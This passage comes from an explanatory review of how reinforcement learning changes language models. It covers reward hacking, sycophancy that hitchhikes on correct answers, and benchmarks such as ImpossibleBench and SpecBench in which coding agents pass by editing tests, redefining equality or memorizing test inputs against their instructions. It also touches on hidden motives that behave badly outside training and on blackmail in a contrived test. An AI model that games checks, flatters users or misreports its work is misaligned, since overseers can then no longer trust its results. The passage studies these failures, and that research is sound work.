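ProRL (2025) trained for much longer than most earlier work. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the trained model solved problems that the base model could not, on tasks where the base model had been weak, such as puzzles with letters arranged in a grid. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports a more extreme case, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct was tested on a family of synthetic programming puzzles and solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The stages mattered because a pass-or-fail reward alone would have had almost nothing to reinforce at the start.

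In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that training can combine simple skills into new procedures. They trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. The trained model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found within 1,024. The five-step example at the start of this section shows how this can happen. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding within 1,024, while one that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 40% chance within 16. The new procedures also worked on a type of problem that the model had never had to solve in training. In related experiments, new procedures appeared only if pretraining had organized the basic skills in a suitable way.

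*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a large gain for a 27-billion-parameter model on a practical task, writing formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. Training raised pass@256 from 85.7% to 96.3%. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model would probably have solved some of the 33 with more attempts. But its pass@256 was still below the trained model's pass@8.

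In other experiments, reinforcement learning taught models when to use the skills they had but added no new ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) first fine-tuned models on an artificial arithmetic task that can be solved by working forwards or backwards. Reinforcement learning then helped a model that had seen only forward reasoning on the problems that suit that method, but not on those that need backward reasoning. A model that had seen both methods learned which one to use for each problem and became nearly perfect.

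These findings are compatible. The base model that Yue and colleagues studied most closely could solve 69% of the competition problems and 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, which left little room for new solutions. The clearest new abilities appear on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds but has the component skills, and where training can progress from easier problems to harder ones. The claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base is therefore wrong for any realistic number of attempts. It is trivially true for unlimited attempts, because a softmax gives every possible response some probability.

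Good evidence supports the narrower claim that short training on standard mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. It is still unclear how far this applies to the largest models, because these comparisons used models of at most 32 billion parameters. Training for sessions with tools may also have a different effect. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work in which it extended a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

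### Gains from random rewards

If training can improve a model by making existing behavior more common, the reward may not have to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before training.

| A response earned 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
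| it gave the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it gave a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from training on coin tosses or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code, which it could not run. Before this training, 65% of its solutions contained code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training on coin tosses raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, nearly half the gain.

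A prompt can produce a similar effect without training. When Shao and colleagues made responses begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A random reward affects model families differently because pretraining determines which habits training can amplify and whether those habits help.

It is less clear why rewards assigned by coin toss amplify any behavior. The average reward is the same for every response, so without clipping the expected update is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which gives common tokens more room to rise in absolute probability than rare ones and so favors behaviors that are already common.

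Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with the same Qwen model, and accuracy often improved without it. They argue instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models because these models produce fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not show similar gains.

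A third explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, the rewards that ignored the correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

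Memorized test problems can't be the full explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems. They took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more task-focused data. They then trained both versions on the same responses with the same coin tosses. The later version gained more on average, by 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of responses and 13.7 versus 2.9 with the other. Because the responses and coin tosses were the same, the difference must come from the models being trained.

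The most striking scores from random rewards are harder to interpret. In the later version, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but it was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain was only 4.5 points. Random rewards push different runs in different directions, so the best result is partly luck. Still, a new training method that improves only Qwen2.5-Math models should be compared with random rewards before anyone credits its reward for the gains.

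### Why responses lose their variety

The entropy of a policy measures how varied its responses are. It is high when probability is spread over many responses and zero when one response is certain. Chen and colleagues quote a relation that Cui and colleagues derived in 2025 (again a different team from the one cited earlier). With the step size η written out, it is

$$H(\pi_{\text{new}}) - H(\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta \, \text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),\; A(x,y)\big)$$

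Entropy falls when probable responses have high advantages. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. The advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is about 0.22, and a small step of size η lowers the entropy by about 0.22η. If the two probabilities are swapped, the same step raises the entropy by about 0.22η. Training on a hard problem therefore increases entropy at first and reduces it once the correct answer becomes the most likely one.

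Cui and colleagues also proposed that performance rises steadily as entropy falls. Chen and colleagues found no such fixed link in their experiments with random rewards, where accuracy sometimes rose along with entropy and low entropy sometimes came with poor accuracy. Low entropy also does not fully explain why trained models have lower pass@k than their base models at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

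In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that when Qwen and Phi models were trained for too long with GRPO, DAPO or GSPO, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. They call this strategy collapse. Roughly, two responses belong to the same strategy if an update that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable, and if both react alike to updates on other responses. On mathematics problems, strategies defined this way largely matched recognizable solution methods.

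The first theorem states that, under certain conditions on step size and response length, training concentrates nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy. The second states that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across varied problems. The explanation of the sudden drop depends heavily on this second theorem, because a model that used only one strategy per prompt could in principle pick the best one each time and lose no accuracy.

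Adding a KL penalty to GRPO did not prevent the collapse. This may be because the penalized optimum still strongly favors strategies with slightly higher rewards. If one strategy earns 0.01 more than another on average and β is 0.001, the optimum multiplies the odds in favor of the better strategy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. To prevent the collapse, Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning, which prompts the model with several solution methods during training and balances progress among them. They report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over strong alternatives.

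Another remedy is to change the objective, since ordinary training maximizes pass@1, which doesn't require preserving pass@k. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes a small change that makes any standard method optimize pass@k instead. The slope of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For k = 8, this is about 5.6 at p = 0.05 and almost zero at p = 0.9, so training for pass@8 gives almost no weight to problems the model already solves reliably.

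### Small weight changes and forgetting

The information argument predicts that reinforcement learning needs very little capacity, and Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction built from two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α is a fixed scale. At rank 1, every row of the correction is a multiple of the same row. For Llama 3.1 8B, rank 1 leaves about 3 million trainable numbers, or 0.04% of the model's parameters.

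Rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning when Thinking Machines trained this model on mathematics with a policy gradient. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information, less than even a rank-1 correction can store. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical training curves. However, a rank-1 correction can change every entry of a matrix, so the result doesn't mean that only a few weights matter. LoRA at higher ranks also matched full fine-tuning in supervised training on small and medium-sized datasets, so this isn't unique to reinforcement learning.

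Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting than supervised training. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, the closest policy that always solves it keeps the correct responses in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the original model is log 4, or about 1.4. Suppose the model instead learns to imitate another author's solutions, and the log-probability of each token is on average 0.4 lower under the original model than under that author. For 500-token solutions, a perfect imitation has a KL divergence of 200 from the original. Both trained models solve the problem, but the second is much further from the original, so its other abilities are more likely to change.

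This argument applies only to the prompts used in training, and it depends on the policy ending up near the closest solution. Forgetting can still occur, as it did when OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO and a KL penalty.

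## Why do behaviours that the reward ignores become more common?

A policy-gradient update raises the probability of a whole rewarded response, including the parts that did not contribute to the reward. If a model's correct answers also tend to flatter the user, training it to be correct will make it flatter more. This is probably why the image generator's pictures drifted towards cartoons, although nobody had asked for that style.

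In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this effect trait hitchhiking. A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity. It hitchhikes when its average level changes even though the reward doesn't target it, because training shifts probability towards responses that have more or less of the trait. They compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

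### Flattery that accompanies correct answers

Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones flatter the user. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 for an answer that flatters and 0 otherwise. Half of all answers flatter, and 30% are both correct and flattering, so the covariance of reward and flattery is

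$$\text{Cov}(R, F) = \mathbb{E}[RF] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[F] = 0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

Suppose a small step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and that of every wrong answer by 0.9. The share of flattering answers rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.51. This increase of 0.01 equals the difference between the two factors, 0.2, times the covariance between correctness and flattery, 0.05.

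If training only reweights answers by correctness, flattery can't rise above 60% in this example, its share among the correct answers. The covariance also shrinks as the model improves, because fewer wrong answers are left to lose probability. When 99% of answers are correct, it is about 0.002.

The covariance has to be measured among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and flatters at the same rates. On each question, flattering answers are just as likely to be correct as other answers. Pooling the two questions gives a covariance of 0.16 between flattery and correctness, but the covariance within each question is 0. A policy gradient only shifts probability between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't directly favour flattery here.

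### The Price equation

The general version of this calculation is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derived it for model training. Let s(x, y) be the trait's score for response y to prompt x, and T its average over the responses the model produces on a fixed set of prompts. For each response, let

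$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

be the factor by which one update changes its probability, like the 1.1 and 0.9 above. This is the importance ratio again, so weighting the old model's responses by ω gives the new model's average. The ratio itself averages 1 over the old model's responses, because the new probabilities sum to one. The score may also change in the update, by Δs, so

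$$T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\omega\,(s + \Delta s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s]$$

Because ω averages 1, $\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s]$ is the covariance of ω and s, and therefore

$$T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{\text{Cov}_{\text{old}}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega\, \Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

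The selection term is the effect of some responses becoming more probable and others less. The transmission term is the effect of changes in the trait's score for the same response. The transmission term is always zero for traits measured from the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

A trait measured inside the model, such as the strength of some pattern in its activations, can change even when the probabilities of all responses stay the same. If an update leaves those probabilities unchanged but raises the measurement by 0.1 on every response, the selection term is 0 and the transmission term is 0.1. The model may have more of the trait, or it may only have started to represent the same thing differently, and we can't tell which from the equation.

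### Hints of varying accuracy

Soubki and colleagues first ran a simulation without a language model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Each response's hidden quality determined how likely it was to earn a reward. Responses also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

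They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four possible answers. Except in a control group, each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B". The model earned a reward only for the correct answer. In separate runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 other questions, each in two versions in which the user suggested different wrong options. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested the other wrong option. It is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for a model that always copies them.

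After 100 updates, the models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Sycophancy stayed near zero when the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints. The Price equation, applied to samples from each successive pair of models, reproduced the total change to within 0.033 in every condition.

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is useless, because the suggested option is no more likely to be correct than any other. Copying hints beats random guessing only if they are right more often than that. The results fit this threshold, but they only place it somewhere between 25% and 50%, since no runs used hint accuracies between those values. A hint that is right only 10% of the time is also informative, because avoiding the suggested option and guessing among the other three gives 30% correct answers.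 The models did not noticeably learn to do this, perhaps because it is only five points better than random guessing.

Unlike the flattery in the earlier example, copying helped the model earn rewards. The model is small, and its responses were limited to 16 tokens, which left no room to write out the working, so it probably gets many of these sums wrong. If so, relying on a user who is right 75% of the time is a sensible policy. But the developer of such a model would have rewarded only correct answers and still ended up with a model that agrees with users when they are wrong.

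### Features inside the model

In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits in the activations of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while GRPO trained it on grade-school mathematics. They found candidate traits with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 32,768 features, with 100 active at each token. Before GRPO training began, they chose 15 features: the five with the strongest positive correlation with reward, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost no correlation.

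They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so the same text always gave the same reading and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, the features with positive correlations generally became more active and those with negative correlations less active, while the control features stayed close to their starting levels overall. The Price estimates of changes over single updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

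Most of the movement happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving. This may be because the model quickly learned to stop after its answer. The prompt was a series of worked examples, which a pretrained model may continue by inventing more questions, and the grader marked the last answer in the text. The features might then reflect a habit, writing on past the answer, that lowered the model's reward. Soubki and colleagues also calculated the initial correlations across all questions together, so some of the features may only indicate that a question is easy.

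### Why a close fit is not a forecast

The Price equation is an identity. Its derivation does not use the reward, and it holds even for an update that changes the parameters at random. A poor fit would have meant a problem with the measurement, such as too few samples or wrongly calculated probabilities. The 0.98 correlation therefore confirms that the sampling worked, without confirming a theory of how training changes traits.

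The equation can't forecast training either, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the equation as accounting. A forecast would need a rule for ω, such as the flattery example's assumption that it depends only on the reward. That assumption fails in real training because all responses share the same parameters. Two findings are more informative than the equation because they could have come out differently. Sycophancy appeared only when copying increased the reward, and a feature's initial correlation with reward generally predicted whether the feature would increase or decrease.

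If a trait is harmful and measurable, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λs from the reward. In the flattery example, the covariance of the new reward with flattery is 0.05 − 0.25λ, so a penalty of 0.2 per flattering answer would cancel the initial pressure toward flattery. The right penalty changes during training as the covariance changes, and any penalty applies only to answers that the detector classifies as flattery. Soubki and colleagues also recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of only testing the final model.

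### Trait Selection Decomposition

Soubki and colleagues' equation can show that flattery rose because flattering responses became more probable, but it can't show why they became more probable. The grader might score flattering responses too highly, flattery might happen to accompany correct answers, or updates on other prompts might have made flattery more likely on these. The covariance could be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A developer would fix the grader in the first case, but in the second the grader is already working correctly.

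*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and misaligned behaviour in AI systems, developed TSD with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They report that they verified it empirically across different training pipelines and models.

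TSD is meant to quantify arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative, so that researchers can compare and test them. It is also meant to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of suppressing the traits. Identifying causes is more ambitious than the accounting that the Price equation provides, and harder to verify, because a breakdown can add up correctly and still assign a change to the wrong cause. The best evidence would be to remove a pressure that TSD identifies as the cause of a trait's spread and find that the trait stops spreading.

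### The influence of the starting model

A trait can also spread because it was common to begin with. If each response has its own logit in a softmax, the average gradient update to that logit is the response's probability times its advantage, so among equally good responses the most common one gains the most. The flattery example left out this effect because its update multiplied the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor.

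Suppose A and B both earn 1, C earns 0, and their probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. A's logit rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. A was 3 times as likely as B before the step and is about 3.4 times as likely after it.

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied a toy model of this kind and calls the effect "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Responses A and B are equally good, and C is worse. If A starts out more likely than B, very small steps along the exact gradient keep increasing the ratio of A's probability to B's as long as C remains. With only A and B, the average update would be zero, so A's lead over B grows because the model is learning to avoid C.

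Early random draws also affect the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations with sampled gradients, runs that started with A and B equally likely ended with very different probabilities for the two. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced these differences, and a KL penalty should too.

How common a behaviour is at the start can outweigh a difference in reward, at least for a while. Geodesic considered a model that can do a task properly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat the grader, which always works. Suppose it starts by doing the task properly 20% of the time, cheating 1% of the time and failing the rest. Doing the task properly has a slightly smaller advantage than cheating, 0.63 compared with 0.83, but its logit rises about 15 times as fast because it is 20 times as common. Once the failures have almost disappeared, only cheating does better than average, and it slowly takes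 over. In this example, the head start only delays cheating from taking over, but training may end before that happens.

In the toy model from the online essay *Physics of RL*, a general habit such as reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. On a log-log plot of starting probability against task diversity, the boundary between where the habit dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor each time. Diversity presumably helps because training reinforces a generally useful habit on every task but a task-specific trick on only one.

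### Motives that look the same during training

The same arithmetic applies to differences that don't affect the reward. Geodesic's last toy model has three internal patterns, which we can think of as motives. One usually fails the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but one of them behaves badly outside training. Because the two successful motives earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common becomes dominant. Runs with different starting mixtures performed identically on the training task but behaved differently elsewhere, so nobody could have told them apart by watching the reward.

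Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. The toy models give each motive a separate logit, which real models don't have, and the dynamics may depend on that assumption. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned language models on mixtures of transcripts to give them a known starting mixture of behaviors. Reinforcement learning then produced results similar to those in the toy models, though these language models were built for the experiment.

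The starting model also limits what the reward can act on, because training does not directly reinforce or discourage a behavior that the model never tries (*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*).

Some unwanted traits are present before reinforcement learning begins. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined three traits of a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced the last two largely to the teacher model that had written the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, while deleting those prompts from the data did not. So a trait found in a finished model may not come from reinforcement learning, and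 removing the examples that seem to cause it may not get rid of it.

### Training on one goal after another

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so each later stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how early goals affect later ones, using small agents that navigate mazes. In each stage, they used PPO to train an agent for 3 million steps to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training and 96 had two, each with its own goal. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

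Nothing in the training specified how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of new pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. After training on a second goal, agents were still drawn to features of the first, even if the second goal didn't share them.

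When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature became much less attractive than it would otherwise have been. This can happen in a simplified model where an object's attraction is the sum of a value for its color and a value for its shape, and training raises both values equally until the goal's total reaches 1.

| Training | Black | Red | Cross |
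|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the agent already prefers crosses when training on the red cross begins. It soon reaches the goal reliably, so little pressure remains to learn about red. It ends up preferring black to red, even though its most recent training rewarded red. Reversing the order of training reverses this preference. Brown and Young likewise found that the order of the stages could considerably change an agent's final preferences.

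Their own method, latent policy gradients, is a more elaborate version of this calculation. It represents an agent by a few adjustable values and simulates how policy-gradient training would change them at each stage. They report that it predicts the preferences of real agents well, including agents from types of training pipeline not used to fit it. The method needs only the sequence of goals, not the trained agent, so it is a forecast in a way that the Price equation is not. But these agents learned from scratch in mazes with a handful of colours and shapes. A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more habits, and nobody has a comparable list of the features it might come to favour.

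## What happens when the score can be raised without doing the task?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The game gives no points for progress towards the finish, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

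Google DeepMind (2020) treats the circling as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. A reward based only on changes in the distance to the finish would have avoided the problem, because those changes add up to zero over a full circle.

Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A policy-gradient update does nothing to discourage it, because the grader affects the update only through each response's advantage. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. One repairs the program, one edits the tests so that they pass, and six fail. The repair and the test edit both earn a reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 1.73 and reinforces editing the tests as strongly as repairing the program.

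The effect is worse when the task can't be done as intended, because only an exploit can earn the reward. If one attempt in eight uses an exploit, it gets an advantage of 2.65, and the seven honest failures get −0.38 each. A few broken tasks in a training set can therefore teach a model to cheat even if the other tasks are sound.

Making the score slightly more accurate doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that when a policy can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy avoids this only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Suppose three answers are truly worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. The proxy ranks the answers correctly, but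 a policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst one 45% of the time scores 0.55 on both rewards, and switching to always giving the middle answer raises the proxy to 0.6 while the true value falls to 0.5. The theorem shows only that such a switch exists. Fully optimizing the proxy in this example would still lead to the best answer.

How a score fails depends on where it comes from. A reward model is an approximation with errors that vary in size across possible responses, and training gradually shifts probability towards responses that the reward model overrates. A check such as a test suite is usually exact about what it measures, but it measures only part of the task, and a policy with access to the computer that runs the check may be able to alter it.

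### Learned scores: quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a learned score can be trusted. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to maximize a proxy's score, while tracking the gold score. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n responses the proxy scores highest and doesn't change the policy.

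The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score's gain followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain is back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for instance, the gain peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4, and none of it is left at 55. Larger reward models had about the same α in reinforcement learning but a smaller β. Lowering β to 0.4 in the example moves the peak out to a KL divergence of 20 and raises the gain there to 1.79.

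Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for values up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

The true score can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong on the unusual responses that training makes common. Random errors don't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true score should keep rising at half the proxy's rate.

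The gold model is a language model similar in design to the proxies, so these curves don't show where the peak would be with human judges. But later work has found the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not eliminate overoptimization. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

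*Chasing the Tail* (2025) examined which proxy errors matter by comparing proxies that were wrong about different parts of the quality range. When a proxy scored the best responses wrongly, results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence and collapsed at a larger one. A proxy that ranked good responses correctly was sufficient even if it was wrong about bad ones. This is expected because the penalized optimum puts most weight on the responses that the proxy scores highest.

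Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true scores of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n random responses is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean, and picking it costs a KL divergence of about log n. A divergence budget of K therefore buys a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data say nothing about the rest. The possible gain is therefore roughly proportional to

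$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

so any budget beyond about log M adds risk without adding benefit. Collecting 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 would raise the ceiling by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the formula explained over 99% of the variation in peak gains. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better for that proxy when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted existing samples and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so log M can't be used directly as a limit for a training run.

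*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward. Training made the answers longer, with more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected four of its earlier errors.

### Cheating on tests

Coding agents offer the clearest evidence on flawed checks, because developers often grade them with tests that the agent can read or even edit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways an agent can pass without fixing the software, including changing the tests or their expected outputs, altering the program that runs the tests, writing code that works only for the visible tests, and searching for a published solution.

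*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures such conduct by altering tests so that they contradict the written specification. The instructions were to stop and report any faulty test and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks built from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug fixes in large programs, when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong value.

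The methods varied by developer. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also recognized particular test inputs, counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

Small changes in the conditions had large effects on GPT-5. All the rates below come from tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

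| Tasks | Conditions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Loose instructions | 92% |
| Short problems | Strict instructions | 1% |
| Large programs | Looser instructions | 66% |
| Large programs | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Large programs | Strict instructions and an option to ask for human help | 9% |

These rates apply to impossible tasks, and a model that can solve a task has less to gain from cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) still found explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy.

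Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the rows and filter the result. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. Among the runs with the largest gaps between the two scores, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorized test inputs.

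Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An honest but limited programmer also produces features that work alone and fail together. This may explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, while more capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. Better programmers build features that work together, and they are also better at finding ways to cheat on a test they can't pass honestly.

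The problem persists in newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and roughly ten times as long when it counted cheating as success.

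### The Hugging Face incident

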